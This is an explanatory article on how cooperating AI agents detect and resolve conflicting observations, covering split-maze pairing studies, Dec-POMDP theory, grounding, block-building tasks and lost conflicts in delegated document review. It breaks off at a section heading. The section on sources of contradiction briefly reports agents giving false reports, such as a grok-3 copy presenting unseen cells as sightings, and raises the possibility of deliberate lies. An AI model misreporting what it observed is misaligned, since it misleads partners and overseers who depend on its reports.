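# How cooperating AI agents resolve conflicting observations of a shared environment

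## Two agents, one environment, two incomplete views

AI agents often share a task, as when language models exchange messages about a piece of software, robots tidy the same house, or vehicles approach the same junction. Each agent usually observes only part of the environment, because of where it is, what sensors it has or which files it can open. The agents therefore tell each other what they have observed, and sometimes their reports cannot both be true, as when one robot reports that a corridor is clear and another reports that it is blocked. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models work in pairs, calls this a *perceptual conflict*, meaning a disagreement about what is true of the environment, such as whether there is a wall in a given place.

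### A maze in two halves

The task in that study is a maze. The researchers give each agent a copy with about half of the cells hidden, so that the two copies together show everything. The drawing shows a smaller maze of the same kind. Cell names give the row, then the column, so (2,3) is in the second row and third column.

```
  Agent 1's map      Agent 2's map      The whole maze

    1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4
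  1 @ . ? .          1 @ ? # ?          1 @ . # .
  2 # ? . ?          2 ? . ? .          2 # . . .
  3 ? ? ? #          3 . # . ?          3 . # . #
  4 . ? . *          4 ? . ? *          4 . . . *

  @ start    * goal    . open    # wall    ? hidden
```

Neither agent receives the drawing on the right. The only short route to the goal takes six moves, through (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3). Its cells appear alternately on agent 1's map and agent 2's, so neither agent can plan the route alone.

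The agents make one move at a time, up, down, left or right, and a move counts only if both agree on it. The game ends when the pair reaches the goal or steps into a wall. Each agent reads its own map, the rules and the conversation so far. Davidson and colleagues prescribe a code word for announcing arrival but no other format for the messages, so the agents may use coordinates, directions or any other description. In the main experiments, the mazes measured six cells by six, walls filled 30% of the cells, and a conversation could last up to 50 turns.

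Suppose the pair has reached (2,2). Agent 1 proposes a move to (2,3) and says the cell is open. Agent 2 answers that (2,3) is a wall. Since both must agree, the pair stops.

To score a game, another language model extracts the agreed route from the conversation. The researchers then check the route against the real maze under many coordinate conventions, so that a pair should not fail just because it counts positions in an unusual way. They also measure partial progress as (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. For a pair that never gets past (2,2), a = 6 and b = 4, so the score is one third.

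### State, observation and belief

The *state* of the environment is everything about it that matters to the task, which in the maze is the positions of the walls and the pair. An *observation* is what an agent receives through its sensors or inputs, here its map. An agent's *partial view* is the part of the environment it can observe. The two maps are *complementary views* because together they show everything, though only the start and the goal appear on both.

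An agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible state. Agent 1's map hides seven cells, each either open or a wall, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible mazes. If agent 1 knows only that about three cells in ten are walls, it should assign a probability of 0.3 to (3,2) being a wall. (Knowing that some route to the goal exists would change this figure a little.) A true and correctly understood message about (3,2) rules out half of the 128 mazes, and seven such messages, one for each hidden cell, rule out all but one.

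As they talk, the agents build a *shared model*, their common record of the facts the task depends on. It is sometimes a merged map written out in the conversation and sometimes only a set of assumptions that both agents act on. It can be incomplete or wrong.

*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines conflict formally. Two systems are in *peer disagreement* whenever they have different beliefs about the same predicate, a statement that is either true or false of the environment, such as "cell (2,3) holds a wall". Each belief is either yes or no. Disagreement is less clear-cut when beliefs are probabilities. If one agent gives the wall a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.4, their beliefs differ, but neither has asserted anything that the other denies.

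### The standard model, and why silence makes planning hard

Planning theory describes such teams with the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, set out the model and proved how hard it is to solve. At each step every agent chooses an action on the basis of its own observations. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on all the actions together. Each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives a single reward. For two agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write this as a tuple:

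M = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

- S is the set of states. In the maze, a state is a layout of walls plus the position of the pair.
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent, here the moves that it can back.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that state s turns into s′ after actions a₁ and a₂. In the maze the pair moves if both agents back the same move, and the walls stay put.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward to the team as a whole.
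- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations that each agent can receive.
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that the agents observe o₁ and o₂. Sensor noise enters the model here.
- T is the number of steps.

Goldman and Zilberstein start from one fixed state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) starts from a probability distribution over states, which suits the maze better because the agents do not know the layout.

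A *local policy* specifies an action for every sequence of observations an agent might have had. A *joint policy* consists of one local policy per agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected reward. Amato illustrates the size of the search by counting policies. With two actions, two possible observations per step and three steps, an agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Two agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies. With five steps, they have more than four quintillion.

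The number of possible policies is only part of the difficulty. A single planner who receives all the team's observations also has many policies to choose from, but can start from the last step and work out the best action for each history separately. Agents who cannot communicate can't do this, because agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do after each history it might have had, and vice versa.

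The proof by Bernstein and colleagues relies on this dependence. The environment shows each agent one position on a very large grid. Each agent names a tile for its position without conferring, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent tiling. To be safe for every pair of positions, both policies must encode the same complete tiling. The problem is therefore NEXP-complete, even for two agents. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Goldman and Zilberstein report the same complexity for agents that do not communicate, even when their combined observations determine the state.

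Communication can change this. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that when sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no policy earns a higher expected reward than one in which every agent reports its true observation at every step. Once the agents pool their observations, the team faces a single agent's problem, which is PSPACE-complete in general. If the pooled observations reveal the state, the problem is only P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time. The split maze is one of these easier cases, because the agents can combine their maps and find the shortest route.

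The proof assumes that every message arrives immediately and intact, and that all agents share one model of the task and know that they share it. Language-model agents fall short of this ideal even before any conflict arises. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents saw complementary parts of a puzzle and could tell each other everything, but most did not do so by default. Contradictions arise when an agent does report an observation, but its meaning, date or content changes before the other agent forms a belief from it.

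### Five sources of an apparent contradiction

In the exchange at (2,2), agent 1 says "(2,3) is open" and agent 2 says "(2,3) is a wall". This exchange has at least five possible causes, which the table compares.

| Source | What lies behind the two statements | Do the agents differ about one and the same fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Different names for one place | Agent 1 gives the row first, agent 2 the column. Agent 2 looks up row 3, column 2, which does hold a wall. | No. They are talking about two cells. |
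| Different viewpoints, both right | Two robots stand in a built maze with a thin screen on the right-hand edge of (2,3). Agent 1 looks in from the left and sees open floor. Agent 2 looks from the right and sees the screen. | No. Each describes one side of the cell. |
| Observations made at different times | The cell has a door. Agent 1 saw it open, and agent 2 came by after it had shut. | No. Each was right at the time, but only agent 2's report still holds. |
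| A misread observation | Agent 2 slips up a row on its map and takes the wall at (1,3) for a wall at (2,3). | Yes. Agent 2 is wrong. |
| A false report | Agent 2's map hides (2,3). It guesses from the wall above and presents the guess as a sighting, or it lies. | Yes, in what they say. A liar may not believe its own report. |

Two agents disagree only when they make incompatible claims using the same predicate. Conflicts that come from differences in naming, viewpoint or time don't meet this condition, and they disappear when the agents state their reports in full ("row 2, column 3", "seen from the left", "at turn 4"). A conflict caused by a misreading or a false report remains even then, and one of the agents has to give way.

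Agents can name cells differently for a while without noticing. In the small maze, the agents' first move is to (1,2). Agent 2 takes this to mean row 2, column 1, which its map hides, so it has no reason to object. The second move is to (2,2), which names the same cell in either order. The agents first contradict each other at the third move. Davidson and colleagues report a real case between two copies of grok-3, a model from xAI. One copy gave rows first without saying so and the other gave columns first, and neither the start at (1,1) nor the goal at (5,5) revealed the difference. The first copy also made a false report in the same exchange, describing two cells as open when its map showed only one of them. A conflict can thus have more than one source, and resolving one may leave the other in place.

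*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) shows each of three agents one side of a block structure, which they must describe to a fourth agent that builds it. Some blocks cover two cells. An agent that sees both cells reports a large block, while an agent that sees only one reports a small block, and both describe their views correctly. Swapping two coordinates can fix a naming mix-up, but no conversion rule can recover the block's full length from the narrower view alone.

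Changes over time cause trouble mainly because agents are seldom told which old observation a new one replaces. *STALE* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents recognize when their memories are out of date, distinguishes two cases. In the first, both observations concern the same attribute, as when an agent has noted that the pair stands at (1,2) and a later message mentions the next step from (2,2). In the second, the new observation concerns something else but implies that the old belief no longer holds, as when an agent has noted that an electric door is open and then learns of a power cut.

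Agents can misread text as well as camera images. In one of the maze conversations, Google's gemini-2.5-flash misread its own map and reported (3,2) as open. When its partner, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, shared its map, gemini-2.5-flash tried to correct gpt-4.1.

False reports are hard to identify from the conversation alone, because an agent can word a guess and a sighting the same way. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) address this by recording what each agent has seen. Two simulated household robots, each run by a language model, start in different rooms and exchange messages. For each robot, the researchers keep one list of the objects it has observed and another that also includes objects it has heard about from its partner. They sort every object in a message into one of four groups: seen by both robots, only the sender,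 only the receiver, or neither. An object that neither robot has seen cannot have entered the message through sight or hearsay, and the researchers class such mentions as hallucinated or forecast. In the split maze, every cell appears on at least one agent's map, so this last group is empty and a guess about a hidden cell always concerns one that the partner can see.

Both maps in the split maze are accurate, and the walls never move, so every conflict comes from how an agent reads its map, names a cell, infers what it cannot see or reports what it knows. The agents can also disagree about where they are, because the maps show where the pair starts but not where it is now. Each agent must infer the current position from the moves agreed so far, and it may lose count. The maps share only the start and the goal, so at most one agent has any other cell on its map, and a dispute about that cell's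 contents is never between two correct readings. With robots and vehicles, a faulty sensor can corrupt the observation itself.

### Facts, plans and goals

Agents can also agree on the state of every cell and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they stand at (2,3), and agent 1 plans to go down to (3,3) while agent 2 plans to try (2,4) first. Both cells are open and both moves are legal. More facts may still settle the dispute, since (2,4) leads only to a dead end, and agent 2 would have no reason to insist on going there if it learned this.

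Davidson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count a disagreement as factual if it concerns the contents of a cell or the legality of a move, and as non-factual if it concerns strategy or a failure of *grounding*, the process by which agents make sure they understand a word, coordinate or claim the same way. A row-and-column mix-up therefore counts as non-factual, even though the agents sound as if they are disagreeing about a wall.

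A Dec-POMDP gives the whole team one reward, so it does not model conflicting goals. Amato describes it as a special case of partially observable stochastic games, in which each agent may have its own reward. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem implies that an agent gains nothing by lying if it shares its team's reward and sending messages does not reduce that reward. A deliberate lie therefore suggests that the agents have different goals. But a fully cooperative agent can mistakenly report a guess as a sighting, so that kind of false report does not suggest a conflict.

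## Establishing that both agents mean the same thing

Two reports about (2,3) can conflict only if both agents use those coordinates for the same cell. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people in conversation make sure they mean the same thing, and Davidson and colleagues use that account to explain why pairs of language models fail.

### Present, confirm, repair

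Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something for a partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The partner may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. Only the last completes the contribution. If the evidence points to one of the others, someone has to repair the utterance, and the cycle starts again.

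In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller gives an address as "forty-nine Skipton Place". The clerk repeats it as "forty-one", the caller says "nine", and the clerk reads the whole address back. They stop when both believe the clerk has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a standard Clark and Brennan call the *grounding criterion*. The criterion is strict here because a wrong house number would send a letter to the wrong house.

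People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply or visibly undivided attention, rather than settling for the absence of objections. When exact wording matters, listeners repeat it back. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated more than 70% of the numbers they were given. When it matters which person or object the speaker means, the listener often uses a different description to check ("Joe Wright, you mean?").

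The difference between these two checks matters in the maze. Suppose agent 1 says "(1,2) is open" and agent 2 replies "(1,2), understood". The reply shows that the numbers arrived intact, but agent 2 may still look up the wrong cell. "The cell just to the right of the start?" would be better because it names the place without relying on the convention in doubt.

Clark and Brennan also argue that grounding depends on the medium. Agents that exchange text can't point at a cell or see what the other is attending to, but they can reread every earlier message, and writing a long message is less trouble for a language model than for a person at a keyboard. Sending a complete map with a note on how to read it is therefore an easy way for them to start.

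Some usual signs of understanding are poor evidence of it in language models. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of agents identified objects from each other's descriptions. Human pairs shorten their descriptions as they settle on names with a particular partner. The agents reused each other's words almost as much as possible, but the overlap was just as high in artificial pairs with no shared history. It therefore did not come from anything the partners had worked out together.

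An agent's confidence may be no better a guide. *CollabSim* (2026) asked agents at every turn how confident they were that they shared an understanding of the task. In the baseline version of a task that ended in a vote, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 voted correctly every time and Meta's Llama-4 never did, yet both reported a confidence of about 0.93. The accuracies are multiples of one third, which suggests very few runs per model.

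### One pair of numbers, two cells

An agent's *reference frame* is the convention it uses to name places. In the exchange between two copies of grok-3 mentioned earlier, one copy gave the row first and the other gave the column first. They disagreed only about the two cells next to the start.

| Cell | Row first | Column first | Agent 1's map | Agent 2's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | (1,2) | (2,1) | open | hidden |
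| Below the start | (2,1) | (1,2) | hidden | wall |

The two maps together show that the pair should go right, and agent 1 proposed moving right to (1,2). It also listed (2,1) as open, although its map hid that cell. Agent 2 looked up (1,2) with the column first, found the wall below the start, and replied that the wall blocked the move right. It suggested moving down to (2,1) instead. It described that cell as hidden on its own map and said it would trust agent 1's report.

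Agent 1 then gave up a correct observation and accepted that (1,2) was a wall, reasoning that a wall on either map makes a cell impassable. It also said that agent 2 had confirmed (2,1) as open, when agent 2 had only repeated agent 1's false report. The two agreed to move down, into the wall that agent 2 had just reported under different coordinates.

Agent 1 never stated its coordinate convention, but its first message implied it. Agent 1 described moving right as going from (1,1) to (1,2), and a move to the right changes the column, so the second number had to be the column. Agent 2 did not draw this conclusion. It even followed agent 1's convention when it called (2,1) the cell below the start, while still reading its own map with the column first.

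The agents could not detect the mix-up by comparing their start and goal cells. Swapping row and column turns (r,c) into (c,r), so cells on the diagonal, where r = c, keep their names. The start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are both on the diagonal, so they would match under either convention.

A shared start in the corner rules out many other mix-ups. If one agent counted rows from the bottom, it would place the start at (6,1) in a six-by-six maze. If it counted from zero, it would place it at (0,0). A square has eight symmetries (four rotations and four reflections), and only two of them keep the top left corner in place. One changes nothing, and the other swaps row and column. A single question about any cell off the diagonal distinguishes them, and that question would have come up on its own if the goal had been at (5,6).

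Other cells reveal the swap only by chance. Suppose agent 1 correctly reports an open cell off the diagonal, and agent 2 looks up its mirror image. About half the time, agent 2's map hides that cell, so agent 2 notices nothing. If each cell is independently a wall with probability 0.3, agent 2 sees a wall in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of cases and an open cell in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Agent 2 is thus more than twice as likely to wrongly confirm a misunderstood report as to object to it. After ten such reports, the chance of at least one objection is about 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. Agents that exchange whole maps at the start will therefore probably find a contradiction early, while agents that discuss one cell at a time may move into a wall before they find one.

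### How much pairs lose

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from ten companies on the six-by-six mazes to measure how much working in pairs lowers performance. There were three conditions. In the first, a model saw the whole maze. In the second, it received both half-maps and had to combine them itself. In the third, two copies of the model received one half-map each and had to talk to each other. Each model played 100 games per condition.

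With the whole maze in view, half the models scored close to perfect. About a third did significantly worse when one model had to combine two half-maps, and almost all did worse in pairs. The table gives results for pairs of identical models. The score is the share of the distance from start to goal that the pair covered.

| Two copies of | Maker | Average score | Games that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
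| gpt-5 | OpenAI | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini | xAI | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.88 | 66% |
| claude-opus-4.1 | Anthropic | 0.85 | 72% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Google | 0.76 | 64% |
| gpt-4.1 | OpenAI | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | Anthropic | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | xAI | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 0.39 | 1% |

On a route of eight moves, a score of 0.39 means the average pair got only about three moves closer to the goal, and only one game in a hundred ended at the goal. The same model can solve these mazes alone. The drop from solo to paired play was especially large in several *distilled* models, which are small models trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Model size does not fully explain the scores, since grok-3-mini far outscored grok-3.

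The 50-turn limit and the length of the conversations are unlikely causes, since most games ended within 20 to 40 messages and the typical message had fewer than 100 tokens (word fragments). But pairs differed from models working alone in more than the need to talk. A model working alone proposed a complete route and could review it before submitting. A pair committed to one move at a time, had to keep track of its position, and lost as soon as it stepped into a wall. The gap therefore also reflects the difficulty of working step by step. The warning that the game was timed and the instruction to hurry may also have discouraged grounding. Models playing alone received the same warning, but they had no partner to check with.

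A few scores are too low because of scoring errors. Copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes split up and explored separately, which the rules did not clearly forbid but the scoring could not handle. The few gpt-5 games marked as failures were also scored incorrectly.

### Grounding and planning

The opening messages of strong and weak pairs look very different. In one game, o3 began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner and that it would write the row first. It then listed all 36 cells of its map and asked about its partner's position and the hidden cells next to the start. In another game, gpt-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant, said that it could move right, and asked what its partner saw around the start, but it proposed no way of naming cells. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps and gave moves as directions. This avoids confusing rows with columns,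 but the agents then have to count moves to work out their position.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 53 pairings of 13 models, with 50 games sampled from each. Two language models read the transcripts and recorded whether each agent aligned on the start and goal, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. From these records the researchers computed a grounding score:

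X = (R + G₁ + G₂) / 8

G₁ and G₂ count how many of the three behaviors each agent showed. R is 2 if the agents merged their maps at the start, 1 if they merged them gradually, and 0 if they never did. Two agents that align and share their maps but never merge them score (0 + 2 + 2) / 8 = 0.5.

Across the 53 pairings, the average grounding score correlated with the average result at r = 0.69, so grounding statistically accounts for about half the variation in results between pairings (r² ≈ 0.48). Games in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead also scored higher, averaging 0.75, compared with 0.47 for games in which they decided each move as they went.

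Grounding and planning are connected, because an agent can plan a whole route only if it knows both maps. In a statistical model that controlled for model strength, model family, maze difficulty and message length, planning accounted for about 38% of the association between grounding and results. A second version allowed the value of planning to depend on grounding. It found no measurable benefit from planning ahead without grounding, but planning ahead was associated with a gain of about 0.24 when the grounding score was perfect.

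The researchers warn that this analysis is observational and does not establish causes. Strong models may simply be better at both grounding and mazes, and a moderately strong factor missing from the analysis could account for the part of the association that runs through planning. When a different language model labeled the transcripts, the associations kept their direction but became weaker. Causation could also partly run the other way, since a pair that hits a wall on its second move has had little time to merge maps.

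A high grounding score doesn't guarantee shared understanding, either. The two copies of grok-3 used opposite conventions, but they stated the same start and goal, exchanged map details and claimed to have combined them, which would have earned them most of the points.

### Who speaks first

Changing which model speaks first comes closer to a test of cause and effect, because the models stay the same. o3 and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 as a pair when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They reached the goal in 52% of games when o3 opened and 31% when gpt-4.1-mini did. Many other unequal pairs showed the same pattern. For example, grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1 scored 0.82 when grok-3-mini opened and 0.66 when gpt-4.1 did.

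A plausible explanation is that the agent that replies imitates the one that opens, so the first message sets the level of detail for both. In one game, gpt-4.1-mini opened by proposing a move to the right, and o3 agreed and suggested another. o3 mentioned rows and columns but never laid out its map as it had when it opened the conversation. In a game that o3 opened, gpt-4.1-mini adopted o3's row-first coordinates and answered its questions cell by cell.

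Pairing different models can make the problem worse. When each was paired with a copy of itself, gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.36 and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39. Paired with each other, they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which model started. Two copies of one model probably share some habits of description, though the grok-3 exchange shows that even copies may name cells differently.

Davidson and colleagues used the effect of the opening in a method they call *relay inference*. A strong model starts a conversation with a weak one, and after two, four, six or eight turns a second copy of the weak model takes the strong model's place. When the handover came after two turns, o3, the strong model, contributed only one message. It had seen only its own half of the maze by then, so it could not have planned the route for the others. Its message still substantially improved the results of both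 gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

They also tried the reverse, starting with two weak models and bringing in o3 later. This helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the weak models had talked. A strong model that joins late has to work with whatever names and partly shared maps the others have produced, and o3 also tends to copy its partner's style.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation that good openings help. However, they do not isolate the effect of the naming convention, because o3's opening message also included an orderly transcript of half the maze and useful questions. Changing only the sentence about rows and columns would show how much that sentence contributes.

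### When both descriptions are right

Agents can use the same names for the same places and still contradict each other because they look from different sides. *CRAFT*, the block-building task introduced earlier, is designed to produce such cases. The structure stands on a 3×3 grid and is up to three layers high. Three agents, the *directors*, describe its walls to the *builder*, which sees only their messages and the blocks placed so far. The drawing shows two blocks in the bottom layer of one test structure, seen from above.

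In a three-by-three grid, one large orange block covers the first two cells of the top row, and one large red block covers the top two cells of the third column. Neither block covers the other five cells.

  Director 1 sees column 1.
  Director 2 sees row 1.
  Director 3 sees column 3.
```

Director 2 sees both cells of the orange block and calls it large, while director 1 sees only its end, at (1,1), and calls it small. The red block looks large to director 3 and small to director 2.

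To reconcile such reports, a listener has to work out what the speaker could have seen. "Small" from director 1 fits either a one-cell block or a two-cell block that runs away from director 1's wall. "Large" from director 2 fits only a block that runs along director 2's wall. Only the two-cell block fits both reports, so they don't conflict, and together they determine the block. If the directors had reported different colors for the same cell and layer, one of them would have been wrong, because color looks the same from every side.

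This reasoning works only if the listener knows which wall the speaker faces, where on that wall the block sits, and how high it is. Nath and colleagues found mistakes about all three. In one game, two directors said a large orange block was in the "middle and right" of their bottom layer. It belonged along director 2's wall, but the builder put it along director 3's. Each wall has its own middle and right, and neither director said which wall it meant.

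Nath and colleagues ran 15 models as directors on 20 structures, for 20 turns each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini always played the builder. Each turn, a program that knew the target gave the builder up to five useful moves, and the builder had to pick the one the directors seemed to describe. This was meant to keep the builder's own reasoning from distorting the results. Progress, an average of three measures of how closely the result matched the target, ranged from 0.675 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash to 0.257 for two other Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-4.6 scored 0.285, well below the 0.631 of Mistral-7B, a small model with published weights.

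Confusion about the length of a block caused only some of the failures. For most models, the most common error was naming the wrong layer. With Claude-Sonnet-4.6 as director, 26% of turns with a useful move available failed because of the layer, 13% because of the position, and 4% because the builder did not know which two cells a block should cover. For Gemini-3-Flash, this last error was the most common, at nearly 10%. As director, it often identified the right block and place but did not say where the second cell was.

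Repair often failed too. In one game, directors run by Qwen-32B told the builder to remove a large orange block from the bottom layer, but the block was in the layer above. The builder's attempt failed, and the directors repeated the instruction on the next two turns instead of checking the height of the stack and correcting the layer.

As a group, the seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open-weight ones on spatial reasoning and message quality but made less progress (0.387 against 0.525). Nath and colleagues suggest that directors that pay closer attention to what only they can see also ask for more corrections. The builder then spends its turns removing blocks, sometimes before there is anything to correct. Across the 15 models, excessive removal accounted for 61% of the variation in progress.

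That explanation rests on a correlation among 15 models. GPT-4o-mini also assigned the communication scores, which no human checked. The builder saw only the current turn's messages, so it could not reread earlier explanations. A more capable builder might have asked better questions or ignored needless corrections.

People also need many exchanges for this kind of task. In a transcript from the human version of the puzzle, the participants took about 30 seconds and 23 turns to settle a single move. They argued over whether a block was green or yellow until one of them added that it was "the long" one. Unlike the Qwen directors, they kept changing their descriptions until one worked.

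### What newer models do

The newest models in the maze study, including gpt-5, came out in August 2025. Copies of gpt-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, while o3, grok-3-mini, gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-pro all did considerably worse in pairs. The *CRAFT* results, from March 2026, include newer models such as Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash alongside much older ones.

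Newer models have become better at solving mazes alone, though unevenly. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of mazes presented as images, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 30%. Solving mazes well alone does not guarantee good teamwork, as gpt-4.1-mini's results showed. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses tasks that are trivial for a single model with full information, so any drop in performance when models work in pairs must come from coordination.

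In other work, agents still fail to exchange what they know. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) concludes that agents cannot yet reliably make joint decisions from partial views, partly because they share too little information. *PARLEY* (2026) attributes 17.4% of the failures in its puzzles to poor grounding, which was most common when agents had to describe pictures to each other.

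Agents cannot always share more, because their observations may be too long to send or in a form their partner cannot read. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) returned to the maze with agents that exchanged only short messages. Asking the agents for a probability for each possible move often worked no better than asking them to name a single move. Results improved consistently once the researchers corrected the stated probabilities to match how often each move proved right, so that a given probability meant the same thing from either agent.

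## How a contradiction comes to light or goes unnoticed

Two agents can name everything the same way and still contradict each other without noticing. An agent can spot a contradiction only if both claims appear in its own *context* (the text a language model reads before it produces its next message) or in a record the agents share. In the maze, an agent can therefore check a report about a cell only if its own map shows that cell. Contradictions are easier to miss when agents report to a third agent, because a summary may leave out one of the claims before anyone can compare them.

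### Two revenue figures

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tracked conflicting figures through a system of this kind. Suppose one document gives a company's revenue for 2025 as A and another gives it as B. A *lead* agent divides the documents between two *workers* to read and summarize. One worker mentions A in its summary. The other reads B, sees nothing odd about it and leaves it out. The lead receives only A, so its report shows no conflict, even though both workers summarized their documents accurately.

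The researchers planted 73 such conflicts in 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work for AI agents. In each task, agents review folders of documents and write a report on possible problems. The researchers created each conflict by replacing a recurring number in some folders but not others. The agents received the usual instructions, with no hint of the changes. A conflict counted as detected if another language model judged that the final report flagged it and compared the two numbers correctly.

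The study compares three policies on delegation:

- *None*: a single agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- *Optional*: the lead may read documents itself, create workers, and give several workers the same documents.
- *Required*: workers read separate shares of the documents, and the lead may not read the documents itself.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each policy, with about the same spending. This gives 73 × 3 × 2 = 438 chances per policy to detect a conflict.

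To find out where conflicts disappear, Zhang and colleagues measured *pair recall*, the share of conflicts for which both figures are present at a given stage:

Rₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[{Aᵢ, Bᵢ} ⊆ Eᵢₜ]

N is the number of conflicts, and Eᵢₜ is the set of figures for conflict i that the agents have at stage t. The term in the sum is 1 if the set includes both figures and 0 otherwise. A lead that has A but not B therefore scores 0 for that conflict, the same as if it had neither.

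| Share of conflicts for which | None | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agents together read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| the workers together reported both | no workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| the lead had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| the final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| the final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Requiring the agents to delegate led them to read more but detect fewer conflicts. The workers read both figures for 301 of the 438 conflicts but reported both for only 106 of those (35.2%). The final reports flagged 58 conflicts, and the published breakdown implies that the lead had both figures for all 58.

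However, having both figures in one context was often not enough to reveal a conflict. The single agent read both figures for about 220 conflicts but flagged only 71. It did not use summaries, so they cannot explain the misses, but the two figures may have been many documents apart, and nobody had asked the agent to compare them.

### One worker or two

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the 301 conflicts by whether a single worker had read both figures, and looked up how the same model had done on each when working alone.

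| Who read the two figures under Required | Conflicts | Detected under Required | Detected by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation helped when one worker read both conflicting figures and hurt when the figures were split between workers. The split itself is the most likely cause, because if the split conflicts had just been harder, the single agent should also have done much worse on them, and its rates on the two groups are close. But which conflicts were split depended on what the workers chose to read, so this was not quite an experiment. Randomly assigning the same documents to one worker or two would settle whether the split was the cause.

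Workers omitted at least one figure in 73.2% of the split cases and in 50.5% of the cases where one worker had read both documents. Giving related documents to the same worker therefore reduces these omissions but does not eliminate them.

The lead's own performance is harder to judge. The final report flagged 72.2% of conflicts when a single contributor supplied both figures, compared with 17.1% when the figures came from different contributors. This gap is weak evidence that leads can't combine reports, because a worker that passes on both figures has presumably often noticed the conflict and described it, leaving the lead little to do but repeat it. The lower rate is also based on only about 35 conflicts.

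### Why optional delegation did best

Under Optional, the lead had both figures for 54.8% of conflicts, more than twice the share under Required. The lead could read documents itself, and workers could overlap, so both figures were more likely to end up in the same context. This explains the advantage over Required well, but less of the advantage over None, where the lead had both figures almost as often.

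When creating workers was optional, Haiku created them in all 22 of its runs. The share of conflicts for which it read both figures rose from 21.2% when it worked alone to 56.2% with workers, and detection rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both figures for only one of 146 conflicts. Both models detected more conflicts than under None (23.3% against 15.8% for GPT-5.6, and 19.2% against 17.1% for GPT-6), but delegation can hardly explain this. Haiku accounts for about 60% of the pooled gain in detection, so the evidence that voluntary delegation helps comes mainly from one model.

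The comparison between None and Required is also less secure than the percentages suggest. It rests on 71 detected conflicts under None and 58 under Required, and Haiku did slightly better under Required than alone. All the conflicts in a task share one report, so they aren't independent, and each model did each task only twice. The researchers chose which GPT-5.6 reports to grade under Required after the fact, and they found three detections that the judge had credited wrongly. Required also combines three changes, since it forces the lead to delegate, divides the documents and keeps the lead away from them, and the study cannot show which of these lowers detection. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and appears in all three models. For GPT-5.6, pair recall fell from 78.8% to 24.0% at that point.

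### Matching claims through a shared record

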